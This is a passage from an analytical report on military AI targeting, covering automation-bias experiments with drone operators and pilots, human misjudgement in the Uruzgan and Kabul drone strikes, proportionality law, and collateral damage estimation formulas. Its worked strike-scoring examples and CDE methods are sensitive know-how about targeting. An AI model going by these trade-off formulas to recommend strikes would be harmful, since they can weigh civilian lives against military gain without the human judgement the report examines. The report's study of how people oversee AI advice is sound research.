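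The rest probably has several causes. The cadets could compare a wing with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only the memory of a symbol they had seen for less than a second. The cadets had also learned how good they were at the task by practising with feedback. They had received military training and some teaching about AI as well, though the study cannot show which of these helped.

About half of the advice was wrong in each experiment, so worse advice does not explain the gap. No armed force would knowingly field a system that inaccurate. People who use an accurate system see long runs of correct answers, which creates a danger that neither experiment tested. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

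At the farmhouse, the tarpaulin hides the evidence that would show whether the label was right, and the crew may not find out for days. In these respects the crew is closer to Holbrook's participants than to the cadets. But a crew that has spent years watching vehicles from the air would know much more about lorries than a student knows about a symbol.

### Drone operators and fighter pilots

Few experiments have used serving drone operators. Wilson and colleagues, at a US Army laboratory, recruited 22 who flew the Gray Eagle or the Shadow. In a one-hour simulated mission, the operators searched for an important person in a busy area while software alerted them to armoured vehicles, and they had to confirm or reject each alert. The software was 90 per cent accurate for half of the operators and 70 per cent accurate for the others.

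Two standard questionnaires showed no difference in trust between the groups. But on a single question, operators with the better system were more likely to say that they would believe the system over themselves when unsure. An hour may be too short for operators to learn how reliable a system is. One that is right 70 per cent of the time has a 38 per cent chance of making at most two mistakes in ten alerts, so operators can easily mistake it for a better one.

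Most of the operators took part after a working day of more than 12 hours. The most tired trusted the accurate system more, and the inaccurate one less, than their colleagues did. This is encouraging, because fatigue could have made them less critical. But dividing 22 people by system and by three levels of fatigue leaves very small groups, and the results do not include how often operators accepted false alerts.

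*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested people who searched for undersea threats with software that pointed out possible targets. They used the cues sensibly, but the cues did not make alert participants more accurate. As participants tired, they became more confident in their false alarms. A commander who asks a tired operator how sure they are may therefore get a misleading answer.

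Scielzo and Lin, who work for the simulator company CAE, report the closest test for collaborative combat aircraft in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (2025). Their 28 participants, 14 who had flown military aircraft and 14 with little or no flying experience, sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four uncrewed jets from a tablet. The software combined the jets' sensor data and scored how likely each contact was to be a real air defence target instead of a decoy. A score above 80 per cent counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could also open the individual sensor readings to check the score.

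Trust averaged 3.8 out of 5 in missions where the advice was good or started well, and 2.4 where it was bad or started badly. Scielzo and Lin conclude that the first few recommendations anchored trust, and that later changes in accuracy did little to shift it. If so, a pilot whose software performs well early in a flight may be slow to notice when it starts to fail. The finding needs to be replicated, because the paper's text and design table give different sequences of good and bad advice for two of the four missions.

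Pilots working with several drones also have to judge which ones to trust. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, describes an experiment by Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues. Thirteen active and retired fighter pilots monitored four simulated drones and chose one for a strike. In some scenarios, one drone made errors. The pilots trusted that drone less but did not lose trust in the others, although earlier laboratory studies might have suggested they would. The faulty drone also added to their workload. Lyons warned that this was one small study and that others should repeat it.

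### The DARPA cockpit tests

A pilot has a more personal reason for caution when AI controls the aircraft they are in. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has studied pilots' trust in AI through its Air Combat Evolution programme, in which AI fights at close range while the pilot in the cockpit manages the wider battle. DARPA (2023) reported that test pilots had made many flights in L-29 jet trainers to measure how far they trusted the AI with the dogfight.

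In at least one DARPA test, a pilot switched the AI off before it could help because he was convinced it would put him in danger, according to The War Zone. This may have been algorithm aversion, or he may have been right about the danger. The account does not include the AI's error rate or what made him think it was dangerous.

In the programme's dogfights with the X-62A, a modified F-16, safety pilots in the cockpit had a switch to disengage the AI but never had to use it, according to Edwards Air Force Base. This is good evidence that the flights stayed within safe limits, but weaker evidence that the pilots' trust was well calibrated, because a pilot who trusted the AI too much would also have left it on.

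The same difficulty affects any count of how often people take control. A briefing on trust in air combat published by the FAA (2022), the American aviation regulator, discusses the self-driving car industry's measure of miles per disengagement. A high figure can mean that the car drives well or that its drivers have stopped paying attention. To tell these apart, somebody has to judge whether each intervention was necessary and look for moments when the driver should have intervened but did not.

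Trust also changes during a test campaign. Wang (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of flights between 2021 and 2023 by an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot in control. The study traced how shifts in the underlying conditions changed people's trust and behaviour. A questionnaire after one flight would have measured trust at only one point.

In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) report the newest of these experiments, which tried to improve how pilots divide their attention. They simulated AI control of a jet during live combat manoeuvres while the pilots did other tasks, tracked where the pilots looked, and tested a system that helped them judge how much attention to give the AI. With this system, pilots performed their tasks better, felt less mental strain and trusted the AI more. The gain in performance is encouraging, but the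 rise in trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the AI too little before.

### Remedies

People who develop military AI often say they want to build trust. According to Defense One (2026), one hope for the cockpit experiment Have Remy is that it will break down hesitation about AI. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the weapons company Epirus, told a conference in September that airmen must trust their systems when a drone attack leaves them only seconds. Hiatt has a point, since a crew that hesitates over a reliable defence may die. But as Wilson and colleagues point out, raising trust should not be the goal if it leads people to use a system when they shouldn't. A remedy should make operators better at telling right advice from wrong, so that r rises without raising w, or w falls without lowering r.

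The simplest remedy is to tell operators how well a system has done in tests. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. However, the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the label the cadets responded to had no bearing on accuracy. A false or outdated test record would most mislead people who, like the cadets, take testing into account.

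A useful record would therefore include a number and the conditions under which it was measured. The farmhouse crew can learn very little from "extensively tested", but they can weigh "right about 40 of the last 50 vehicles it flagged in this valley" against their own judgement, provided that somebody has checked all 50.

Forces could also require operators to answer before they see the advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a period of deliberation first, or advice that appears only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures of this kind reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals. But Holbrook's participants always answered first, and they still changed their answers most of the time when the advice disagreed. The West Point cadets also answered first. Answering first is not enough by itself, and it may encourage some people to defend a bad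 first answer.

When sensor operators enter their own identification before seeing the software's label, the commander has a record of any disagreement between them. If an operator enters "drilling rig" and changes it to "launcher" 20 seconds later, the commander can ask what changed the operator's mind. If the operator sees the label first and agrees with it, the commander seems to have two independent opinions but may have only one. Answering first takes time, so it is not an option for a crew with only seconds to respond.

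Drills with planted errors give operators practice at catching mistakes that good systems seldom make. If a detector gets one label in 100 wrong and an operator handles 20 labels a shift, the operator will encounter a mistake about once every five shifts and may never learn of it. In a simulator, a trainer could plant two wrong labels in every shift and reveal them afterwards. The Patriot crew's training had lacked this kind of practice.

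None of the experiments described here compared drills of this kind with ordinary training, so the case for them is indirect. The drills could also lead operators to reject good advice, because an operator who sees mistakes in a tenth of the labels during training may expect the same in combat. Trainers would need to tell operators the real error rate and include plenty of cases in which the software is right and the operator's first impression is wrong.

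The drills would also produce a measurement that forces badly need. The trainer knows the right answers, so he or she can measure w for each operator. An operator who accepts 10 out of 50 wrong labels after first answering correctly has a w of 0.2. If the trainer measures r in the same way, the formula gives the accuracy of that operator with that system. The published results of the air battle experiments in Las Vegas include scores for people and for software, but not this measurement.

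Explanations help if they give the operator something to check. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested people who managed uncrewed vehicles with automated advice. Showing them more of the reasoning behind the advice helped them decide when to follow it, but showing a confidence score did not improve accuracy, speed or workload. Some earlier studies found that graded warnings helped people who were busy with another task, so a confidence score may still be useful to a pilot in combat.

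This is consistent with the problem of the 87 per cent figure on the crew's screen, which gives the operator nothing to compare with the picture. If the display showed "long cylinder, four axles, no drilling mast visible", the operator could count the axles and look for a mast under the tarpaulin. But explanations can also mislead people. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that explanations that are simplistic or take a lot of mental effort can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

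All of these remedies work only if the operator has time to use them. An operator without time to check advice will switch to it at nearly the same rate whether it is right or wrong, and the team's accuracy will fall between the operator's and the machine's. More staff, shorter shifts or fewer drones per pilot may then help more than a better display. Evidence on workload is still limited. Scielzo and Lin had participants avoid hostile boats as an extra task in some missions and found no consistent drop in performance, perhaps because the task was too easy.

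A force could set the limit on drones per pilot by experiment. Pilots would fly simulated missions with three drones, then four, then five, while trainers planted wrong target labels at the same rate each time. Trainers would stop adding drones once pilots began to let more of the wrong labels through, even if the pilots still felt in control.

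## Judgement: reading a situation correctly

Judgement here means working out what is happening and what people intend when the evidence is incomplete or deceptive. The crew over the valley has to decide what the two men are doing with the lorry from a distant, partly blocked view. Nobody can tell them which labels are wrong, as a trainer could in a simulator.

Judgement differs from classification, which assigns a label. A crew may correctly label an object a "missile launcher" and still misread the scene if the men are mechanics stripping a wreck for parts. Judgement also differs from valuing outcomes. Even if a crew knew exactly what the lorry was for and who was in the house, a commander would still have to decide whether the strike was proportionate.

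### The case for leaving judgement to people

The argument that nobody can delegate judgement to software has four steps:

1. A lawful and sensible strike depends on reading people's intentions and the context in which they act.
2. Software matches patterns and cannot do this.
3. The people in the team can do it under the conditions of a real operation.
4. So people must decide.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues from experience. In August 2009 Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking the platoon and closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place and hit two fellow Rangers, one with a bullet and the other with a ricochet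 that nearly blinded him.

Ramos thinks handing such decisions to a machine would be a mistake. In a war zone, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers infer intent from context, behaviour and social cues, while software compares pixels with patterns it has learned. "AI computes; it does not judge", Ramos writes, and more data or computing power will not change that.

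The essay concedes that software combining the sensor reports and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009. It also concedes that autonomous weapons may work where there is little clutter, such as at high altitude or over the open ocean. A Reaper flies at high altitude, but the people it watches are on the ground, where there is clutter.

Appearance is a less reliable guide to whether people are lawful targets than to whether equipment is. A working enemy launcher is a military object even while its crew is asleep, so identifying it correctly is most of what is needed to establish that it is a lawful target. The men beside it cannot be classified by appearance alone, because whether they are taking a direct part in the fighting depends on what they are doing and why.

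### Is the limit on software permanent?

In *Beyond Belief*, a US Army War College essay, Hill and Gerras (2024) warn against confusing "we should not do it" with "we cannot do it". People want to outperform machines and do not want machines to make life-or-death choices, but neither wish is evidence of what the technology will be able to do.

Ramos's description of software fits a vehicle detector better than it fits the general AI models of 2026, which accept images, video and text together. Given the farmhouse video and the morning's reports, such a model can suggest that the men are preparing a launch, mending a pump or setting up a drill, and what to look for to tell these apart. It may do this by matching patterns, but that does not settle whether its answers are right, which is what matters to the family in the farmhouse.

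A fluent explanation can still be inaccurate. The chatbot that misread the Chinese ship's cargo was also interpreting a situation from incomplete evidence, and its account was convincing enough that aircraft took off. However, one failure does not show how often chatbots make such errors, and people misread intelligence too.

Even with better models, reliable examples would still be scarce. Engineers can usually check whether a detector has found a lorry by looking at the picture. But to check a reading of intent, they need to know what the people in the picture were really doing, and a strike can destroy the evidence. For almost three weeks in 2021, American commanders defended a strike on a car in Kabul that they believed was carrying a bomb. The driver was an aid worker running errands, and software trained on the commanders' records from those weeks would have learned to classify his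 behaviour as a bomber's.

Deception is the other lasting problem, because an enemy who discovers what the software classifies as harmless can imitate it. People fall for disguises too, but two crews may disagree about what they see, while a hundred drones running the same model are likely to make the same mistake.

A good test would use drone footage of people whose intentions investigators later established, with attackers and harmless people in realistic proportions. Software, experienced crews and mixed teams would all get the same few minutes of video. Without such results, the second step justifies caution about today's systems but not a permanent rule.

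### Can people do it?

In a law review article, Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who "perceives the world accurately" and "understands rationally". Soldiers in recent wars have fallen short of this ideal. According to CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men.

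That figure is a share of the casualties, so it does not show how often people misread a scene. Calculating that would also require a count of the times soldiers looked carefully and held their fire. In a reply to Heller, Bo (2025) disputes the claim that autonomous weapons will be far more accurate than people and considers the comparison itself flawed. Official investigations of two strikes show in more detail how people go wrong.

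### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

A Predator crew following three vehicles through Uruzgan province reported a possible weapon at once, but was less pleased to hear about a child. The vehicles carried more than 30 civilians, including shopkeepers, students and families. About a dozen American special operations soldiers were on foot a few miles away. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) reports that the drone crew in Nevada, video analysts in Florida, the crew of an AC-130 attack plane and the unit on the ground observed the convoy for more than four hours.

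The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, a version of the Los Angeles Times' reconstruction, shows how early suspicion set in. At 5.08 a.m. two of the drivers flashed their headlights. Six minutes later, the ground unit radioed that its commander intended to destroy the vehicles, but he still had to establish that the people in them were armed and an imminent threat. At 5.37 the analysts reported at least one child. The camera operator doubted the report, and the pilot passed it on as "two possible children", along with a possible rifle.

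When the passengers stopped at dawn and knelt on blankets, the camera operator correctly said they were praying. The crew took this as confirmation that they were Taliban. By 7.38 the crew were calling the children "adolescents or teens" in their messages. Two minutes later the commander decided he had enough evidence, citing weapons that nobody had clearly identified, the number of men, and intercepted phone calls about an attack. The convoy then turned away and was soon 12 miles from the soldiers, but the crew interpreted this as an attempt to outflank them. Helicopters fired shortly before 9 a.m. The Americans counted 15 or 16 dead, while village elders counted 23, including boys aged three and four.

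Major General Timothy McHale led the investigation. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) summarises his conclusions that the drone crew reported inaccurately and ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force, and that command posts failed to analyse the situation properly. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) adds that the crew wrongly concluded that the vehicles were rushing to attack.

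Haste explains little of this, because McHale credited the ground commander with letting the situation develop for several hours. There was no shortage of staff either. Geographical Imaginations points out that the commander in Florida doubled every position on the analysts' shift. However, the extra people were looking at the same narrow picture.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Three days before this strike, an attack at Kabul airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. According to U.S. Central Command (2021), the team responsible for strikes received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further attacks in the 36 hours before the strike. A white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly. As many as six Reapers were watching a compound linked to the Islamic State when a white Corolla stopped there at 8.52 a.m. and two men collected a bag.

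Drones followed the car for eight hours. In the afternoon several men loaded it with items that the team took for explosives. At 4.51 p.m. it backed into a courtyard three kilometres from the airport, and at 4.53 a Hellfire missile hit it, killing three men and seven children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker who collected water as part of his job. According to Airwars, an official told investigators that Ahmadi had loaded the car "carefully" and "gingerly", and the way he loaded it counted towards the decision to strike.

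Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated the strike. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, he explains that the attackers of 26 August had used a computer bag, so the bag that changed hands at the compound looked suspicious. He thought the intelligence was probably sound but that the team had linked it to the wrong car and house.

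General Kenneth McKenzie, who led Central Command, said both that the strike was not rushed and that there had been no time to develop a pattern of life, a record of what people in a place normally do. Both statements can be true, because the team had eight hours to watch the car but only about two minutes to watch the courtyard where it stopped. Trees and an overhang blocked part of the view. CBS News reports that the video showed a child there two minutes before launch and that nobody noticed at the time. The support teams flying the drones could add context only through a chat window.

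The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) blames the civilian casualties on execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and finds no violation of law. Human Rights Watch (2021) disputes the legal finding because it sees compelling evidence that the team did not take all feasible steps to protect civilians.

*AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) lists the Kabul strike as a case in which automated analysis of movements misclassified the car. The Pentagon keeps its full report secret, but its public findings attribute the error to how people interpreted the intelligence and the car's movements, and do not mention automated analysis.

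### Right observations, wrong conclusions

Both teams saw some things wrongly, especially where children were concerned. But much of what they saw was really there, and they drew the wrong conclusion from it.

| What the team saw | What it inferred | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Uruzgan: passengers kneel at dawn | Taliban fighters | Travellers at prayer |
| Uruzgan: the convoy turns away from the soldiers | An outflanking move | Travellers on their way to the main road |
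| Kabul: men load containers with care | Explosives | Water |
| Kabul: a large fireball follows the missile | Explosives in the car | Most likely a propane tank |

Bayes' rule shows what is wrong with these inferences. An observation should change a belief only if it is likelier under one explanation than under the other:

New odds = old odds × P(observation | attackers) / P(observation | travellers)

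Suppose the Uruzgan crew was 80 per cent sure that the convoy was hostile, which is odds of 4 to 1. If attackers and travellers are equally likely to stop for dawn prayers, the prayers should not change those odds. If attackers would turn away from the soldiers one time in ten and travellers five times in ten, attackers are a fifth as likely to turn away. The turn should therefore cut the odds to 0.8 to 1, leaving the crew only 44 per cent sure. In fact, the crew treated the prayers as confirmation and explained away the turn. Counting neutral evidence in favour of a belief and discounting evidence against it is called confirmation bias.

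Said called the Kabul strike "very unique" and advised against generalising from it, but Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that his own account casts doubt on the methods of the whole drone programme. Earlier cases support this argument, including Uruzgan, where much the same reasoning was used 11 years before. In Raqqa, Syria, in 2016, the American-led coalition watched a building for six hours, thought it saw weapons and tactical vests, and killed at least seven civilians, according to Airwars. In Ramadi, Iraq, in 2015, a person seemed to be dragging "an unknown heavy object", which was a child.

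These cases became public because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often people read a scene correctly. They do show that people can misread one even with hours of video and dozens of observers. In Uruzgan, the analysts in Florida had noticed a child more than three hours before the strike, but the warning weakened at each stage on its way to the commander. Said told reporters that the Kabul strike, too, was an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). The third step can therefore hold for someone in the team without holding for the team's decision.

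Software could have helped with parts of the work. A detector could have searched the Kabul courtyard for small figures while people watched the car, and a log could have kept the word "children" from changing to "teens". But a program set to look for a white Corolla near that compound might well have picked out Ahmadi's car too.

People's failures are therefore a weak argument for letting software decide. The four steps also leave out cases where neither people nor software can tell what is going on. The First Additional Protocol covers these cases by requiring attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt.

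### Moral deskilling

Even good software might make people worse at judging situations. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's staff college, base this claim in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and work out what to do about it. Aristotle thought people acquire it by practice, as they become brave by doing brave things. Ringquist and Thompson argue that deferring to software is also a practice, and that a commander who accepts recommendations day after day gets into the habit of not deliberating, even if the recommendations are accurate and unbiased. They call the result moral deskilling. They don't want forces to give up the software, and add that people who routinely ignore useful tools may lack prudence.

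In *Controlling Command*, Giordano and Annett (2026) similarly fear that an illusion of precision and neutrality can hide moral disengagement. A commander may feel less need to think about the people in the farmhouse when the request arrives with a score of 87 per cent.

Both arguments are about habits, and neither includes measurements. Ringquist and Thompson discuss Israel's use of AI in Gaza to show how fast targeting has become, but decline to assess whether it has deskilled the commanders involved. They also assume that working without software builds good judgement. It may not if nobody corrects the mistakes, and a crew that never learns who was in a vehicle could become more confident without judging situations better.

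If deskilling occurs, a force could easily miss it. The operator in the earlier formula is right 72 per cent of the time alone, and accepts 90 per cent of right advice and 20 per cent of wrong advice. With software that is 90 per cent accurate, the team is right 93 per cent of the time. If the operator's own accuracy falls to 60 per cent, the team is still right 91 per cent of the time. But if a new kind of camouflage cuts the software's accuracy to 50 per cent, the team with the weaker operator is right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent with the original operator. To detect the loss early, trainers would have to test operators with the software switched off, before and after a year of using it, on scenes whose outcome is known.

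### What the farmhouse crew would need

A person's approval adds judgement to the farmhouse strike only if that person could discover that the software was wrong and stop the attack. To do this, they need information, time and the authority to refuse.

The officer who approves the strike needs more than the label. In Uruzgan the ground unit could not see the convoy, so its commander relied on radio reports that played down the presence of children. An officer who sees only "missile launcher, 87 per cent" is no better placed. It would help the officer to watch the video and earlier footage of where the lorry came from, call someone in the town who knows the farm, or ask a sensor operator who has watched people drill wells in this valley. Some of this has to be arranged before the drone takes off. Deveraux (2026), a US Army War College monograph, argues that policy on autonomous weapons should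 define appropriate human judgement throughout an engagement, instead of fixating on what an operator can do after switching the weapon on.

Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). When a crew judges how long they have had to check a target, they should count from the last important change in the scene. For example, they may be watching a lorry that could belong to drillers or to an armed group that has already fired. If the lorry pulls into a yard, the crew will have learned little about who lives there from the hours they spent watching it on the road. They should also ask how long it would take to see something that shows whose lorry it is. If drillers usually raise their mast within an hour, a commander who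 approves a strike after two minutes has not waited long enough to see whether the mast goes up. Waiting may also give the armed group time to fire again, so the commander has to weigh that danger too.

In Uruzgan, the analysts in Florida could report seeing a child, but the commander on the ground decided whether to strike. At the farmhouse, the sensor operator should be able to halt the attack by saying that the men may be drillers, without proving it. A force can check whether people really have this authority by counting how often they use it. Suppose 5 per cent of the requests that reach an officer are mistaken. The chance that 100 requests include no mistakes is about 0.6 per cent, so an officer who has approved all 100 has almost certainly approved at least one attack on the wrong target.

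## Weighing consequences: civilian harm, military gain and strategy

Even if the lorry beside the farmhouse is a rocket launcher and the two men are fighters preparing to fire it, the commander still has to decide whether destroying it justifies the danger to whoever is in the house.

This decision requires predicting how likely the missile is to destroy the launcher and how many civilians it is likely to kill. Software can help with these predictions, and investigators can later compare them with what happened. The decision also requires judging how much civilian harm the launcher's destruction is worth, and nobody can check that judgement afterwards by counting deaths.

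### The proportionality rule

*Additional Protocol I of 1977*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), sets out the rule on proportionality twice. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Under Article 57, the people in charge must not launch such an attack, and must cancel or suspend one already under way if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive.

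"Expected" and "anticipated" mean that the rule concerns what the attackers could foresee. A reckless strike can be unlawful even if it kills nobody, and a strike that kills a family can be lawful if the attackers took every feasible precaution and had no reason to expect anyone there. "Concrete and direct" excludes vague hopes, for example that another explosion might discourage the armed group.

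A commander cannot calculate whether an attack meets the rule, because harm and advantage have no common unit. At the farmhouse, the harm would be deaths, injuries and a ruined home, and the advantage would be rockets not fired and perhaps a safer road for troops. Even if there were a common unit, "excessive" doesn't mean "greater than", and the Protocol gives no ratio at which harm becomes excessive. Some attacks would clearly be excessive, such as flattening an occupied block of flats to kill one lookout. In other cases, experienced commanders with the same facts may disagree. According to the report of an ICRC expert meeting, doubts regularly arise over whether specific attacks complied with the law.

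A strike that passes this test may still be unlawful because attackers have a separate duty to take precautions. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert account of how the law of war applies to cyber operations, explains that attackers must try to minimise civilian harm whether or not the expected harm is excessive. If waiting an hour is feasible and would achieve the same result with less danger to the family, the commander must wait. Article 57 also covers the choice of target. If destroying a bridge on an empty road would give a similar advantage to destroying the launcher, the commander must choose the attack likely to endanger civilians less.

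At a round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021), a speaker from the Israeli military, giving a personal view, pointed out that Israel and the United States are not parties to the Protocol. The speaker added that customary law, which binds all states, is widely accepted as requiring certain precautions, though states disagree about their exact scope.

Criminal law has a higher threshold than the Protocol. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that the harm would be "clearly excessive" compared with the "overall" military advantage, as an article in JUSTICE emphasises. A commander can therefore break the Protocol's rule without committing this crime.

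### What armed forces already calculate

The American military predicts harm to civilians with a method called collateral damage estimation, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes in detail. The military has since revised the manual, most recently in July 2024, but the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) still teaches the method in five levels. The course lasts five days, and students can use a calculator in the practical exam. It ends with a one-hour introduction to automated tools, which the exam does not cover.

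An analyst first draws a circle around the point where the missile should hit. The radius allows for the reach of the blast and fragments, and for errors in where the missile lands and in the target's mapped position. The analyst combines the two errors by squaring them, adding them and taking the square root. If nine missiles in ten land within 6 metres of the aim point, and a lorry's mapped position is accurate to within 8 metres with the same confidence, the combined error is 10 metres.

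If the circle contains no civilian buildings or people, the estimate is "low" and the analysis ends. If it contains the farmhouse, the analyst goes up a level and tries to shrink the circle, for example with a different weapon or a fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground. At level 5 the analyst estimates casualties, using tables of how many people usually occupy each kind of building. If the tables suggest that three people are in the farmhouse, and that the strike would kill one in five people in a house at that distance, the estimate would be 0.6 deaths.

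An estimate of 0.6 civilian deaths is an average over many similar strikes. It could mean a 60 per cent chance of killing one person, or a 20 per cent chance that the house collapses and kills all three people inside. A commander might reasonably regard these risks differently, but the estimate is the same for both.

Some value judgements are built into the calculation. At the first three levels, the circle is drawn so that an unprotected person standing outside it has less than a 10 per cent chance of being seriously wounded. That limit was somebody's choice, and a limit of 1 per cent would have produced larger circles and fewer "low" estimates. Software that automatically draws the circles applies the same choice to every strike.

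According to the manual, the results are not an exact science. The method leaves out weapon malfunctions, people who walk or drive past, and secondary explosions, such as stored ammunition set off by a missile. The last omission is serious at the farmhouse, because the rockets on the lorry might explode with more force than the missile. A commander who sees an estimate of 0.6 deaths may not realise that it excludes what could be the greatest danger to the family.

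The estimate also assumes that the crew has the right target, but according to the manual, most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentification. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the two men are drillers, and the missile would kill both, expected civilian deaths rise by 0.2 to 0.8.

The manual sums up the method in five questions. The fourth is how many civilian casualties the attack is likely to cause. The fifth is whether the harm is excessive compared with the expected advantage, and whether a higher commander should decide. The tables help answer the fourth question but contain nothing about the fifth.

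Under the American military's 2015 manual, an operation's rules could set a cut-off for estimated civilian casualties. A strike expected to exceed it counted as sensitive and needed special review. The cut-off determined who had to review a strike, not whether it was lawful. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon removed these cut-offs from its doctrine in 2018. A fixed number is easy to apply, but it can encourage people to treat any strike below it as acceptable.

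Forces can improve the predictions by checking them against actual deaths. Defense Daily quotes the argument that recalibrating the method could correct estimates that are systematically too high or too low. For example, if analysts predicted an average of 0.6 deaths per strike across 100 strikes and investigators found 90 deaths instead of 60, analysts could raise similar estimates by half. This requires a reliable count of the dead, and the American military's count for Somalia was far below that of Airwars.

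### How many deaths is a launcher worth?

The commander at the farmhouse can strike now or wait until the lorry drives onto an open road. Striking now has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the launcher before it fires again, with 0.6 expected civilian deaths. Waiting reduces expected civilian deaths to 0.1 but cuts the chance of success to 50 per cent, because the men may fire or escape.

Before planning software can score these options, somebody has to set an exchange rate between the launcher and civilian deaths. Let V be the number of civilian deaths that the launcher's certain destruction is held to be worth:

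Score = P(launcher destroyed) × V − expected civilian deaths

Striking now scores 0.8V − 0.6, and waiting scores 0.5V − 0.1. The scores are equal when 0.3V = 0.5, so striking now scores higher only if V is greater than about 1.7. The table also includes the option of not attacking, which scores zero.

| V | Strike now | Wait for the open road | Do not attack | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
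| 0.1 | −0.52 | −0.05 | 0 | Do not attack |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | Wait |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | Strike now |
| 5 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 0 | Strike now |

The forecasts are the same in every row, and only V differs. A commander, a staff officer or a programmer set V, perhaps months earlier and without calling it a value for human life. If the screen shows only "strike now: recommended", the officer who approves the strike may be accepting somebody else's V without knowing it.

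Part of V depends on facts. If intelligence suggests that the launcher will fire ten more rockets at the town, and one rocket in ten kills somebody, destroying it would save about one life. Software could help with that estimate. But the launcher may also threaten soldiers or block a supply route, and no forecast can convert those effects into a number of civilian deaths.

Better forecasts can still make the choice easier. If a second drone could follow the lorry and raise the chance of success after waiting from 50 to 70 per cent, striking now would be better only if V were above 5. If the second drone raised it to 80 per cent, waiting would be better at any value of V, because it would offer the same chance of success with less harm. People who disagree about what a launcher is worth could then agree to wait. Using software to search for such options avoids the need to weigh lives against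 military gain, and it also supports the legal duty to take precautions.

The formula is a model, not the legal test. It leaves out injuries and damage to the house, and it counts any score above zero as a reason to attack. The law does not use V, so a commander who set V at 5 would get a recommendation to strike now but might still have a legal duty to wait.

### Omand's proposal: weights on the record

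David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, thinks commanders should set such values openly and let software apply them. In 2014 a commission he chaired concluded that nobody could program autonomous weapons for ground operations to comply with the Geneva Conventions. Advances in AI had changed his mind by June 2026, according to *Drone warfare with a moral code*, an Engelsberg Ideas article adapted from his remarks at a science festival.

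Omand argues that a person who approves a strike already makes weighted trade-offs, such as military effect against civilian harm, or confidence in the intelligence against the need to act quickly. A trained system could make the same trade-offs using weights that human commanders assign. These weights would be "explicit, logged and auditable", unlike those behind a decision a person makes in three seconds under fire. Omand does not claim the machine would be a moral agent, and would hold the commander who set the weights accountable for its mistakes.

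The proposal has an advantage over current practice because it records the weights commanders use. A commander who strikes the farmhouse now has acted as if V were above 1.7, even if nobody wrote that down. If another commander waits in an identical case, the force is valuing civilian lives inconsistently and may never notice. With a log, the force could see the inconsistency, and lawyers could question a weight before anyone acted on it.

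One objection is that some considerations should not be treated as weights. Suppose V is 20 and there is only a 40 per cent chance that the lorry is a launcher. If it is not, the two men are drillers and the missile will kill them. Striking now would have an expected value of 0.4 × 0.8 × 20 = 6.4, against expected deaths of 0.6 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.8. The score is 4.6, so the software would recommend attacking a lorry that is more likely to belong to civilians than to fighters. A large enough V can outweigh almost any doubt about the target, but the duty to verify a target applies however valuable it may be. Programmers could require verification before the software scores a strike, but somebody would then have to decide how much certainty is enough.

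Weights also cover only the factors their designers anticipated. If the men walk away from the launcher with their hands up, or an ambulance stops at the farmhouse, a formula without a term for surrender or medical care will give the same score as before. Omand says the weights must be adaptive and sensitive to context, like rules of engagement. But a person adapting them must notice the change in time, and if the software adapts them, the commander no longer fully controls the weights for which he or she is accountable.

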